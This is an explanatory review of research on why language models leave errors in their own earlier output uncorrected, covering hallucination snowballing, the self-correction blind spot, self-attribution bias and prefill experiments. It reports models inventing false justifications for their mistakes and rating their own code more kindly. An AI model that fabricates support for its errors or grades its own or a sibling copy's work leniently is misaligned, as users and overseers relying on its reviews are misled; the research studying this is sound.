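# Why language models defend errors in their own earlier output, and whether they extend this to text by other copies

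## Errors a model recognises elsewhere but leaves in its own text

A language model will often correct a false statement in a user's message but leave the same statement uncorrected in its own answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives a simple example, in which the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the false statement is "The answer is 3." When Tsui puts that statement at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue, the model ends its turn without writing anything more. When the statement instead follows the question in the user's message, the model replies that the answer is wrong and should be 2, and explains why.

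The sum belongs to a set of 286 questions that require no reasoning, such as which letter comes after A or which of two numbers is larger. Tsui calls a mistake in the model's own turn an internal error, and the same mistake in someone else's message an external error. "Leniency" means that a model catches an error less often, or rates it more kindly, because of where the text appears or who seems to have written it.

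Leniency does most harm where no person reads the text between steps. Many companies now run models as agents, which work through a task in many steps using software tools. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Self-Correction Illusion* that one agent's intermediate reasoning often becomes another agent's input. An error that nobody flags is passed on with it. Coding agents also review the program changes they have written.

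### What a chat model has to go on

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible next token is. It adds one token to the sequence and repeats the process, so what it has written becomes part of its input. It cannot delete tokens during this process, so it can correct an error only by writing more.

Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text and then usually train it further on dialogues, but each dialogue is still one long sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, explains how software turns a chat into that sequence. A program stores the chat as a list of messages, each with a role: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, and "system" for standing instructions on how the model should act. Agents commonly also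 have a "tool" role for results from tools such as a calculator. A chat template, the fixed format that comes with the model, joins the messages and their role tags into the single text that the model receives as input. Special markers in that text show where each message begins and whose it is.

Chat models depend heavily on the markers. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were built from the same base model but use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. To get a reply, the software normally adds the marker that opens an assistant message and lets the model continue from there. If the programmer leaves this marker out, the model may go on writing the user's message instead of answering it, because it continues whichever part the markers assign to it.

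A chat model has no separate record of what it wrote. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's developer guide for the Claude models, describes an interface that by default keeps nothing between requests. The developer sends the whole conversation each time, including the model's earlier replies, and Anthropic tells developers that they can write those replies themselves. A sentence that Claude produced and one that a developer wrote for it reach the model in the same form, under the same tag.

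Models can partly infer from a text whether they wrote it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that larger chat models predict the next token with more confidence when the text so far is their own than when another model wrote it, even where the two models' answers sound much alike. This is partly because a model assigns higher probability to the tokens in its own text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models whether someone had inserted text into their earlier messages. The better models noticed only some of the insertions, relying on cues such as an unfamiliar style or stray formatting. An experimenter can therefore influence a model's guess about who wrote a passage.

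Experimenters usually do this with a prefill, which is text they place in the assistant's turn so that the model continues it as its own. "The answer is 3" is a prefill in the first version of Tsui's test. Programmers have long used prefills for routine purposes, such as opening a reply with a bracket so that the model continues in the right data format. The software only has to leave off the marker that would close the assistant's message, and the model continues from where the text stops.

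Many researchers also use the word for a complete assistant message inserted earlier in the conversation, before a follow-up question. Anthropic distinguishes the two. As of December 2026, its interface accepts an unfinished reply only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error for later ones, but callers can still make up earlier assistant messages. Outside researchers therefore cannot run the 1 + 1 test in its original form on the newest Claude models. Tsui had the same problem with most commercial models, so the main results in *Self-Correction Bench* come from models whose weights anyone can download.

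Prefilling places text in the assistant's turn that the model did not write, so the text's position no longer shows who wrote it. Researchers call text that the model generated "on-policy" and text by another author that they show to the model "off-policy". (A "policy" in machine learning is the rule by which a system chooses its next action, here its next token.) Tsui's "3" is off-policy although it sits in the assistant's turn. Conversely, if someone copies a model's answer from a chat and pastes it into a new conversation with that model as a user, the answer is on-policy text under a user tag. An experiment that changes only the tag cannot measure the effect of real authorship, and much of the disagreement over leniency arises because some experiments changed the tag and others changed the authorship.

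### Silence, invented support and kind ratings

Leaving the 3 in place is one of several ways a model can respond to its own faulty line. Studies of leniency have measured at least three behaviours, and a model may show one without the others.

In the simplest case, the model never mentions the error. Chen and colleagues insert a wrong value in the middle of a model's written reasoning, for example that 5 × 16 = 96, when the product is 80. They then ask the model to check its reasoning and correct any mistake, without telling it which step is wrong. The model may use the 96 and reach a wrong result. It may also recalculate the product and reach the right result without ever mentioning the 96. Whether this second outcome counts as a correction depends on the scoring. Tsui checks whether the final answer is right, while Chen and colleagues credit a correction only if the model names the wrong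 claim and rejects it, so the same reply can pass Tsui's test and fail theirs. A silent repair is probably good enough for a person who reads only the last line, but it doesn't help a second program that takes the 96 from the middle of the reasoning.

A model can also invent support for its mistake. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It said no and offered the factorisation 13 × 745 as proof. (9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685.) In a new session that did not include the first answer, GPT-4 said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. The effect also appeared outside arithmetic. When asked whether any US senator had both represented New Hampshire and attended the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 said yes and named John P. Hale. When asked separately where Hale went to college, it said Bowdoin.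 Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing, where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Invented support is worse than none, because it gives the reader a second false statement that looks like evidence for the first. These errors were also on-policy, meaning that GPT-4 wrote the first answer itself rather than being given it by an experimenter.

In both cases the model has to find the faulty line for itself. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, instead ask it for a verdict. For example, a model writes some code, and they then ask it to score the code for correctness or security risk on a ten-point scale. They also make the same request in a new conversation, where the code appears in a user's message. If the model scores the code more favourably when it appears in its own turn, Khullar and colleagues call this self-attribution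 bias. Because the question is about the text, the model cannot pass over it, and a favourable score is a different failure from a missing correction. A model might never volunteer a correction yet mark its own work harshly when asked, or it might spot a small slip yet still give the work as a whole too high a mark.

### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A model may leave its own error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to identify the error, or because it has the knowledge and fails to use it. Tsui calls these knowledge deficiency and activation failure. The output looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A model that lacks the knowledge has to become more capable, while a change in training or in how the text is presented may be enough for one that has the knowledge but doesn't use it.

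Testing a model on the same error in its own text and in external text can help separate a lack of knowledge from a failure to use it. If the model corrects the error only in the external text, it has the knowledge to do so, and something else must explain why it leaves the error in its own. If it misses the error in both, it may not know better, or something may have kept it from using what it knows in both cases. This ambiguity is a particular problem when one copy of a model reviews another's work. Both copies have the same gaps in their knowledge, so a missed error doesn't prove favouritism.

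Models tend to go wrong where their knowledge runs out, so a collection of a model's genuine errors would contain many that it could not have recognised anywhere. Tsui therefore injects errors from outside and keeps the wording and surrounding context the same in both conditions. As a result, the "own" error is the model's own only because of where it is placed, and few models today would say unprompted that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui warns against using results on injected errors to estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in everyday use.

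The two conditions also differ in where the model starts writing. In the internal condition, it continues a turn that has already begun and can stop after a complete sentence. In the external condition, it starts a new turn and has to write something. The design cannot separate the effect of this difference from the effect of the role tag, and Tsui makes claims only about conversational role, not authorship. The 1 + 1 example shows that a sentence's place in the conversation can determine whether a model corrects it. It does not show whether the model leaves the sentence uncorrected because it identifies the sentence as its own.

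Leniency is also easy to confuse with self-preference, a model's tendency to choose its own text over a rival text. Khullar and colleagues note that this preference can have innocent causes, since a strong model's text may really be better. Earlier research that they review traced part of the preference to familiarity, because models give higher scores to text they can predict more easily, which usually includes their own. Neither cause can explain leniency in an experiment that uses the same text word for word and changes only where it appears, because the text's quality and style stay the same.

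Researchers have put forward four explanations, and more than one may be true. A model may be pushed to stay consistent with what it has already said. Its training data may contain too few examples of writers correcting themselves. Whether a model treats a statement as open to challenge may depend on the statement's message role. Committing to a choice may itself make the model more confident in it. Researchers disagree about whether the model must have actually written the text for this failure to occur, whether reasoning models (which developers train to write out long reasoning, with checks and reversals, before answering) still fail in this way, and whether a model is equally lenient towards text by another running copy of itself.

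## The view that models keep their text consistent with what they have already said

In May 2023 Zhang and colleagues argued that models defend their errors because they learn in training to continue a text coherently. After a wrong answer, the coherent continuation is a false justification of that answer. Researchers at the time usually attributed false statements to gaps in a model's knowledge. Zhang and colleagues doubted that gaps could explain every case, because a model often rejects its own false claim when someone asks about it separately.

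### An answer before its explanation

GPT-4 began its reply about 9677 with "No", before writing out any of the work needed to check whether the number is prime. By hand, that check means dividing 9677 by every prime up to 97. The "No" then became part of the input for every later token. A statement that a number isn't prime usually leads to a factorisation, and GPT-4 wrote 13 × 745. Since 9677 is prime, any factorisation would have been false. GPT-4 could still have admitted the mistake, as Zhang and colleagues saw it do in a few cases.

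Zhang and colleagues predict snowballing when the model answers before it explains and the question is too hard to answer in the single step that produces the first token. The first condition almost always held in their tests. GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT, which then ran on the older GPT-3.5, did so 98.40% of the time. The researchers suppose that models copy people, who usually answer a yes/no question before giving reasons.

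Their argument for the second condition comes from complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, chooses each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many calculations at once, but the layers run one after another, and a longer question doesn't add more layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that such a pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates this result.

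Checking whether a chain of flights connects two cities seems to lie outside this class, because a longer chain has more links to follow in turn. Testing whether a number is prime also seems to lie outside it. Both claims rely on standard but unproven conjectures. A model gets around the limit by writing out its working, because it runs through its layers again for each new token, with the earlier results in its input.

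But the theorem applies to questions of unlimited size, and Zhang and colleagues concede in a footnote that their argument holds only above some level of difficulty. Their flight questions involve 14 cities. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that some transformer with d layers can solve this kind of problem for up to 2^((d−20)/2) cities, so 28 layers are enough for 16 cities, and many large models have more. The prime numbers in the tests lie between 1,000 and 20,000, and a large model could in principle memorise all of the about 2,100 primes in that range. Complexity theory therefore doesn't prove that GPT-4 had to guess on these questions. GPT-4 may have had enough layers to answer them in one step but not have learned how.

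Later research supports the idea that models often settle on an answer early. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines first-token probabilities in 18 models. In 16% to 47% of instruction-tuned models' false answers, the right answer still had appreciable probability when the model committed to a wrong one.

An answer may even be settled before the model writes anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked five small models to reason step by step and then choose between two options. They recorded each model's internal activity just before the reasoning began and used it to predict the final answer. On most tasks the predictions scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored lower, from 0.69 to 0.88, on logic puzzles, where written reasoning generally helped the models most.

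Cox and colleagues then pushed the models' internal activity towards the opposite answer. The models often switched answers, and some invented a reason. One justified a wrong verdict on a sentence about sport by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. This looks like snowballing without an earlier wrong answer in the text, although the push may have produced the false reason directly, since the researchers applied it at every token.

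### Three sets of 500 questions

To test their hypothesis, Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set is about whether a number is prime, and the correct answer is always yes. The second is about whether any US senator both represented a given state and attended a given college, and the correct answer is always no. The third is about whether a series of flights leads from one named city to another, given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, and the correct answer is again always no.

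The errors are easy to check because every question in a set has the same right answer. A model that wrongly calls a number composite will normally offer factors, and one that wrongly finds a route will name a flight that doesn't exist. Zhang and colleagues extracted the false claim from each wrong answer and asked the same model about it in a new session. They did the extraction by hand for the flights and with ChatGPT's help for the other two sets. GPT-4 had factored 9791 as 13 × 751, so they asked it whether 9791 is divisible by 13 and then whether it is divisible by 751. GPT-4 said no both times. For the flights, they supplied the list again and asked whether the flight the model had named was on it. They counted a false claim as snowballed only if the model rejected it in the new session.

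| Question set | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: own false claims rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: own false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Average | 60.13% | 67.37% | 83.40% | 87.03% |

Average accuracy was 39.87% for ChatGPT and 16.6% for GPT-4, the newer and generally stronger model. After each wrong answer, the model justified it. Zhang and colleagues added an open model, Llama-2-70B-chat, for the 2024 version of their paper. It answered 66.67% of the questions wrongly and rejected 93.67% of its own false claims.

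If answering first causes errors, then reasoning first should reduce them. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question, average errors fell to 9.40% for ChatGPT and 3.87% for GPT-4, and neither model got any senator questions wrong. When GPT-4 still erred, it again rejected about 95% of its false claims in a new session, because a mistake partway through the reasoning can also lead to further false statements. The instruction didn't help Llama-2-70B-chat, whose error rate stayed at about 67%. It also helped less with compound questions, which asked about three numbers, states or pairs of cities at once. GPT-4 got 56.87% of those wrong, and the researchers again saw models commit to answers too early.

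Changing how the software selects tokens made little difference. A higher temperature makes a model choose less likely tokens more often, which might have led it to the right first word. At a temperature of 0.9, GPT-4's average error rate was 81.67%, compared with 83.40% at zero. Zhang and colleagues also tried beam search, in which the software develops several continuations and keeps the most probable, so it could drop an answer that starts badly in favor of one that starts well. With ten continuations, Llama-2-70B-chat did better on primes and worse on senators, and its average didn't change.

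### Checks whose right answer is "no"

A model's rejection of its earlier claim does not by itself show that it had the relevant knowledge. The correct answer to the checking question is "no" for every proposed factor and every invented flight. For the senators, "no" is correct for at least one of the two questions about the named person. A model that answered "no" to everything would therefore reject all of its false claims and appear perfectly informed. A control would test whether the model also accepts true claims, such as that 9685 is divisible by 13. Neither version of the paper reports such a control.

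The danger is greatest for the primes, because the wrong first answer there is also "no". When Zhang and colleagues reran their tests in March 2024, GPT-3.5's errors on primes had risen from 67.8% to 94.6%, and the share of its own false factors that it rejected had risen from 36.9% to 99.4%. A stronger habit of answering "no" to questions about numbers would produce both changes, so the second increase does not by itself show that the model had become better at division.

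Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, found this kind of habit in GPT-4. They mixed the same 500 primes with 500 composite numbers, so that always giving the same answer would score 50%. Without step-by-step reasoning, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 59.6%, and the June version, which called almost every number composite, scored 51.0%.

The same doubt applies to the success of step-by-step prompting on primes. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) examined how the March version of GPT-4 replied to a prompt of that kind. The model would list a number's possible factors, state without doing any of the divisions that none of them worked, and conclude that the number was prime. They then tested it on 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30, and it called most of those prime too. A model with that habit gets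 nearly every answer right on a set made up entirely of primes. GPT-4's drop from 74.8% to 7.4% errors on primes may therefore be due more to a change in what it guesses than to better arithmetic.

A general habit of saying "no" can't explain all the results, though. In 2023 ChatGPT accepted 63% of its own false factors. On the senators and flights, the models' original errors were "yes" answers, and they then answered "no" to the check. Zhang and colleagues also asked whether John P. Hale had represented New Hampshire, and GPT-4 correctly said yes. The flights are the best evidence because checking one requires only the list in the prompt, so it is hard to argue that GPT-4 lacked the knowledge.

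Even there, the check doesn't establish why the false claim appeared. The new session removed the wrong answer, but the model was also asked directly about a single flight, which hadn't happened in the original conversation. The model might have rejected the flight if asked about it in that conversation, right after the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, so they can't separate the effect of the earlier answer from the effect of a direct question.

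Later models seem to do better on at least some of these problems. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) summarises earlier work in which frontier models reached almost perfect accuracy on small networks of connected points, the abstract form of the flight questions. In the March 2024 rerun, however, GPT-4 still got 76.2% of the flight questions and 98.8% of the prime questions wrong when it answered directly.

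### Replacing the first error

A more direct test of the consistency view is to change the first false statement and see what happens to the later ones. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) did this with three models, including OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, in *From Architecture to Output*. Their own questions produced at most one usable error, so they switched to SimpleQA, a collection of difficult factual questions. They gathered 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and built further claims on it. The models did not correct themselves in any of these answers.

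They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, inserted the right one, and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. So what a model writes early influences what follows, as the consistency view predicts. Chakrabarti (2026) also found in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that one unsupported claim makes the next more likely, and that this effect is stronger in larger models.

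But inserting a different wrong fact worked just as well. Among the 97 answers where the model refused neither replacement, 54.6% were free of later errors after the right fact and 60.8% after the new wrong one, a difference well within chance. If later false claims arise because they support an earlier one, the new wrong fact should have led to about as many as the original. Sadi and colleagues suggest that any replacement may break a chain of elaboration that the original fact had started. Some of the later errors may also have been unrelated to the first.

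The models also lacked the right facts. When Sadi and colleagues asked the original questions again in a separate request, the models answered only 2 of 111 correctly. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, who chose claims that a model could check, whereas SimpleQA's questions are about obscure matters. But it means that a run of errors is not in itself evidence of suppressed knowledge. Almost two-thirds of the answers came from one small model, ALLaM-2-7B, so the result is weaker evidence about the two larger models.

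### A theorem about growing errors

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a mathematical account of why generating an error makes it hard to correct. Tsui's term "self-correction blind spot" refers to the fraction by which a model's success at correcting errors falls when the same errors appear in its own output instead of in external text.

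They treat the model's internal state after each token as a list of numbers. A matrix J describes how a small change in the state at one token alters the state at the next. Multiplying these matrices over a whole passage gives a matrix F, which describes how a small change at the start alters the state at the end. They count an error as such a change. Its effect depends on the spectral radius of F, written ρ, which is the size of F's largest eigenvalue (roughly, the most that F stretches any one direction). Applying F repeatedly makes the change die away if ρ is below 1, but makes changes in some directions grow if ρ is above 1.

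Their main theorem is that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. They argue that the model's own error then spreads into the probabilities of the following tokens, until the wrong continuation looks at least as likely as the right one. They say that an external error enters the prompt as a fixed token and doesn't disturb the state this way. The theorem assumes that J stays within a fixed bound, that each state equals the previous one plus an adjustment, and that F has only one largest eigenvalue.

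The proof depends on a contrast between the two kinds of error that doesn't fit the experiments it is meant to explain. A model processes its own earlier words as fixed tokens, just as it does external text, and in Tsui's tests the experimenter inserts both kinds of error in the same way. The definition of F doesn't depend on who wrote a token or which role tag it carries. The assumption about states is also doubtful, because a transformer adds adjustments from layer to layer while it processes one token, whereas the equation adds them from one token to the next. The claim that models with ρ below 1 can correct themselves relies on the error's effect fading, which would seem to make the error harder to notice.

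A second theorem concerns words such as "Wait", which Tsui found often prompt a correction when placed after an error. Petrova and Vejsiu calculate that the word must disturb the state by more than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) to do this. This threshold is positive only when ρ is below 1, and according to their main theorem there is no blind spot in that range. They report a ρ of 1.31 for Llama-3-8B, which makes the threshold negative, so any word should work. They acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous once ρ reaches 1, yet they explain the success of "Wait" with a ρ of 0.95.

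The paper's measurements agree with its main theorem. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B and QwQ-32B, had ρ values of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. But the two pairs differ in training as well as in ρ, and four text models are too few to show which matters. The paper also gives the average blind spot across these models before any correction as 64.5%, which matches the average it quotes from Tsui's study of fourteen other models, but the four figures average about 36%. For these reasons, the theorem adds little support to the consistency view.

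### A user's error is part of the text too

A model's input includes the user's message as well as its own words, and false statements in that message also cause errors. Zhang and colleagues compare snowballing to models accepting false assumptions in questions, such as which linguist invented the lightbulb. In *PHRBench* (2026), 18 models answered science and programming questions with a statement added to the prompt. Accuracy was on average 7.7 percentage points lower when that statement was false than when it was true. For GPT-5.2, accuracy dropped from 61.6% to 44.7%.

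In Tsui's example, the model corrects "The answer is 3" in a user's message but not in its own reply. If models only kept their text consistent with whatever came before, the sentence should have the same influence in both places. Zhang and colleagues can't explain this difference from their data, because they never showed a model its own wrong answer and false justification in a user's message.

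A defender of the view could say that a model keeps text consistent within one speaker's words. People often contradict one another in conversation but less often contradict themselves within a reply, and a model trained on human writing would learn both patterns. This is plausible, but the explanation then depends on how the model tells speakers apart and how often speakers in its training text take something back.

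## The view that models were not trained to correct themselves

The example dialogues that developers use to turn a base model into a chat model almost never show an assistant correcting itself partway through an answer. Tsui argues that models often know enough to correct their own errors but leave them in place because of this gap in the training data. The argument grew out of a dispute in 2023 and 2024 about whether language models can correct their own reasoning.

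### Failed attempts at self-correction

In 2023 several research groups reported that a model gives better answers if a program asks it to review its first attempt and try again. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced some of these gains to the program's checking each answer against the correct one and stopping once they matched. The model was therefore never asked to revise a right answer, and on a multiple-choice test even random second guesses would have raised its score.

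With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without it, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round of review and was 41.8% after two. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two rounds of review, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

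Incomplete first requests explained some of the other gains. In one writing task, earlier researchers had told the model the full requirements only when they asked it to review its work. When Huang and colleagues put the requirements in the first request, the first answer scored 81.8 and the review lowered the score to 75.1. They also had copies of ChatGPT criticise one another's answers to the maths problems. With nine responses per problem, this debate reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

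Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested separately whether models can find mistakes and whether they can correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple problems, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects that people swap, and marked the first mistake in each. They then asked five models which step contained the first mistake, if any. GPT-4 did best, but was right only 52.87% of the time. The problems were clear enough that people without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was and let it continue from there, it did better on all five kinds of problem. Tyen and colleagues concluded that models fail to correct their reasoning mainly because they can't find their errors.

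*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, similarly found no reliable evidence that a model can improve its best first answer just by commenting on it, except in tasks that suit the method unusually well, such as those where the model can check parts of the answer separately. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, for example from a program that runs the model's code. It also worked after training on large numbers of corrections.

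Later studies have found similar difficulties. According to *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models have trouble locating the first mistake in a student's solution even when they can see a correct solution. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to improve their answers over several turns. Without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8% and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1%. When Lee and colleagues told the models what was wrong, large models produced nearly perfect answers within five turns.

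These results didn't show whether the models lacked the knowledge to see their errors or had it and didn't use it. Huang and colleagues asked models to review only their own answers, so the study couldn't show whether the same models would have caught the same errors in someone else's. Tyen and colleagues had GPT-4 review PaLM 2's solutions rather than its own, so leniency towards its own text can't explain its failures. They expected PaLM 2's results to be biased because it was judging its own solutions, but they left it to later research to compare how models judge their own work and another model's.

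Natural errors also make it hard to compare models. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one did. It suggests this is because a stronger model avoids the easy mistakes, so those it still makes are harder to fix. A low correction rate may therefore reflect the kind of errors a model makes more than its ability to correct them.

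### The same error in two places

Tsui avoids both problems by giving every model the same errors and showing each error twice, once in the model's own turn and once in the user's message. *Self-Correction Bench*, which Tsui first released in July 2025 and has since revised, contains three sets of questions. One has 286 trivial questions, including the 1 + 1 example. Another has 1,313 questions from GSM8K. For each of these, GPT-4.1 added a mistake, such as a misread problem, a bad plan or a calculation error, to a correct solution, and a second model checked that the mistake led to a wrong answer.

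The remaining 448 questions use errors that language models made in earlier research on harder maths. In one, the task is to count the ways five Democrats, five Republicans and an independent can sit around a circular table with each party sitting together. The solution correctly finds two ways to arrange the three groups, but then treats each party as if it were sitting in its own circle. It counts 60 orders for each party instead of 120, and so gets 7,200 seatings instead of 28,800. These errors are more realistic than a false sum, although the model under test didn't write them.

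Tsui tested 14 open models, from small ones such as Llama-3.1-8B to the much larger DeepSeek-V3, all without reasoning. Four of them had a reasoning mode, which Tsui switched off. Tsui used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each reply ended with the right answer. On a sample of 238 replies, its judgments agreed with those of two other models in 95.0% of cases.

The measure of leniency is the self-correction blind spot:

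blind spot = 1 − (accuracy on internal errors ÷ accuracy on external errors)

The result is 0 if the model does equally well in both places, 1 if it never recovers from an error in its own turn, and negative if it does better on its own errors. Llama-3.1-8B originally answered 1.9% of the GSM8K questions correctly when the error was internal and 65.2% when it was external, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 0.971. After extra training that included examples of correction, the figures were 36.3% and 55.6%, and the blind spot fell to 1 − 0.363/0.556 = 0.347.

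The average blind spot across the 14 models was 64.5%. The table below shows their average accuracy on each set and in a third condition, in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after the internal error.

| Question set | External error | Internal error | Internal error followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
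| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Individual models differed widely from these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the internal errors and Qwen3-14B from 0.4%. Scout did much worse on the two maths sets, at 24.0% and 26.3%. No model recovered from more than 58% of the internal errors in school maths, even though the models solved 88.1% of those problems on average when the error was external.

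Two Anthropic models whose interface still accepted a prefill showed the same pattern less strongly, with an average blind spot of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Tsui also tested two kinds of problem outside mathematics, taken from the collection by Tyen and colleagues. One requires following objects that people swap, and the other requires working out an order from clues. Four open models had an average blind spot of 62.8% on these. Qwen3-14B solved 99.6% of the swapping problems when the faulty solution was in the user's message, but 9.6% when it was in the model's own turn.

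### Correction words in training data

Developers usually train a base model on example requests with good answers, then train it further towards the answers that people prefer. Tsui points out that both steps favour polished writing. Someone who notices a slip while writing a sample answer will normally fix it before submitting, so the training data contains neither the slip nor the correction. Many developers also use examples written by other models, but those models were trained on people's polished answers too.

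To check this, Tsui counted words and phrases that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hold on". In five widely used collections of ordinary training examples, the median example contained none, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. When the error was external, the models' replies contained 179.5% more of these words in school maths and 73.6% more in harder maths.

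The counts are a rough measure. "But" and "however" have many uses apart from correcting a mistake, and reasoning models write much longer answers, which can contain more of any word. The counts also don't measure how often assistants in the ordinary collections correct a user. Such corrections must be fairly common for the training-data view to explain why models handle external errors so well.

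A stronger test is to add the missing examples to the training data and see whether the blind spot shrinks. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B for two passes over 5,306 pieces of reasoning written by reasoning models. The blind spot, averaged over the three question sets, fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples came from non-mathematical sources, but the model improved on the maths problems too. Since so few of the examples could have taught it mathematics, it must have learned a general habit of correcting itself.

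Part of the fall in the blind spot came from worse performance on external errors. In school maths, the model's accuracy on these dropped from 65.2% to 55.6%, which reduces the blind spot even if accuracy on internal errors stays the same. Had it stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot after training would have been 44.3% instead of 34.7%. But most of the fall came from better performance on internal errors, where accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

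Besides corrections, the training examples taught the model to write out its reasoning at length, which might help it reach the right answer for other reasons. Tsui also trained the model on a reduced version of the same examples and concluded that the error-correcting content accounts for a large share of the effect. But even the reduced examples went through multiple-choice options and ruled out wrong ones, which is close to trying an answer and correcting it. So it is still unclear how much of the improvement came from corrections alone.

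Even if examples of correction remove the blind spot, their absence may not have caused it, because training can often suppress a behaviour whatever its origin. If models left errors in place to stay consistent with their earlier text, as Zhang and colleagues proposed, enough examples of writers changing their minds would probably weaken that tendency too. The two views are also compatible, because a model learns what counts as a coherent continuation from its training text. If that text contains very few corrections, the most coherent continuation of an error will rarely be a correction.

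The Qwen3 models complicate the argument. Their developers trained them to answer both with and without long reasoning, so the models had seen many corrections. With reasoning switched off, they were still among the weakest models in the study. Qwen3-32B recovered from 0.4% of the internal errors in the trivial questions, 5.0% in school maths and 8.3% in harder maths. A model can evidently learn to correct itself in one format but not in another. Tsui attributes this to the chat template, which specifies the kind of answer to write. The training data would therefore have to include corrections in the same format as the answers that need them.

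### What the word "Wait" changes

Tsui noticed that several reasoning models often began with "Wait" when they continued from an internal error. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot of the 14 other models by 89.3%, with no further training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less on average. In school maths, "But" raised accuracy on internal errors from 18.3% to 61.1%, and "Wait" raised it to 79.6%.

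A single word can't teach a model arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to solve these problems. Tsui suggests that the ability comes from the base model's training text, in which words like "Wait" often come before the writer reconsiders something. Measurements of the models' internal activity also suggest that the word's effect is largely independent of how a model represents message roles.

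Some ordinary models write such words without help. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model inserted an error, and the first model then continued. In one problem about overtime pay, the altered text gave a worker's overtime rate as 1.5 times her normal rate. Llama 3.3 70B calculated with that figure, then noted that the problem gave 1.2 and changed the calculation. Another reply included "Wait a minute, let me double-check that".

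Recovery was still far from complete. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B solved 96.4% of the problems normally but 43.1% after an error was inserted into its solution. The smallest model, Command R7B, fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. Silver and colleagues warn that the inserted errors may have been unusually easy to notice. Their results suggest that these models learned some ability to correct themselves from ordinary training, and that larger models use it more often.

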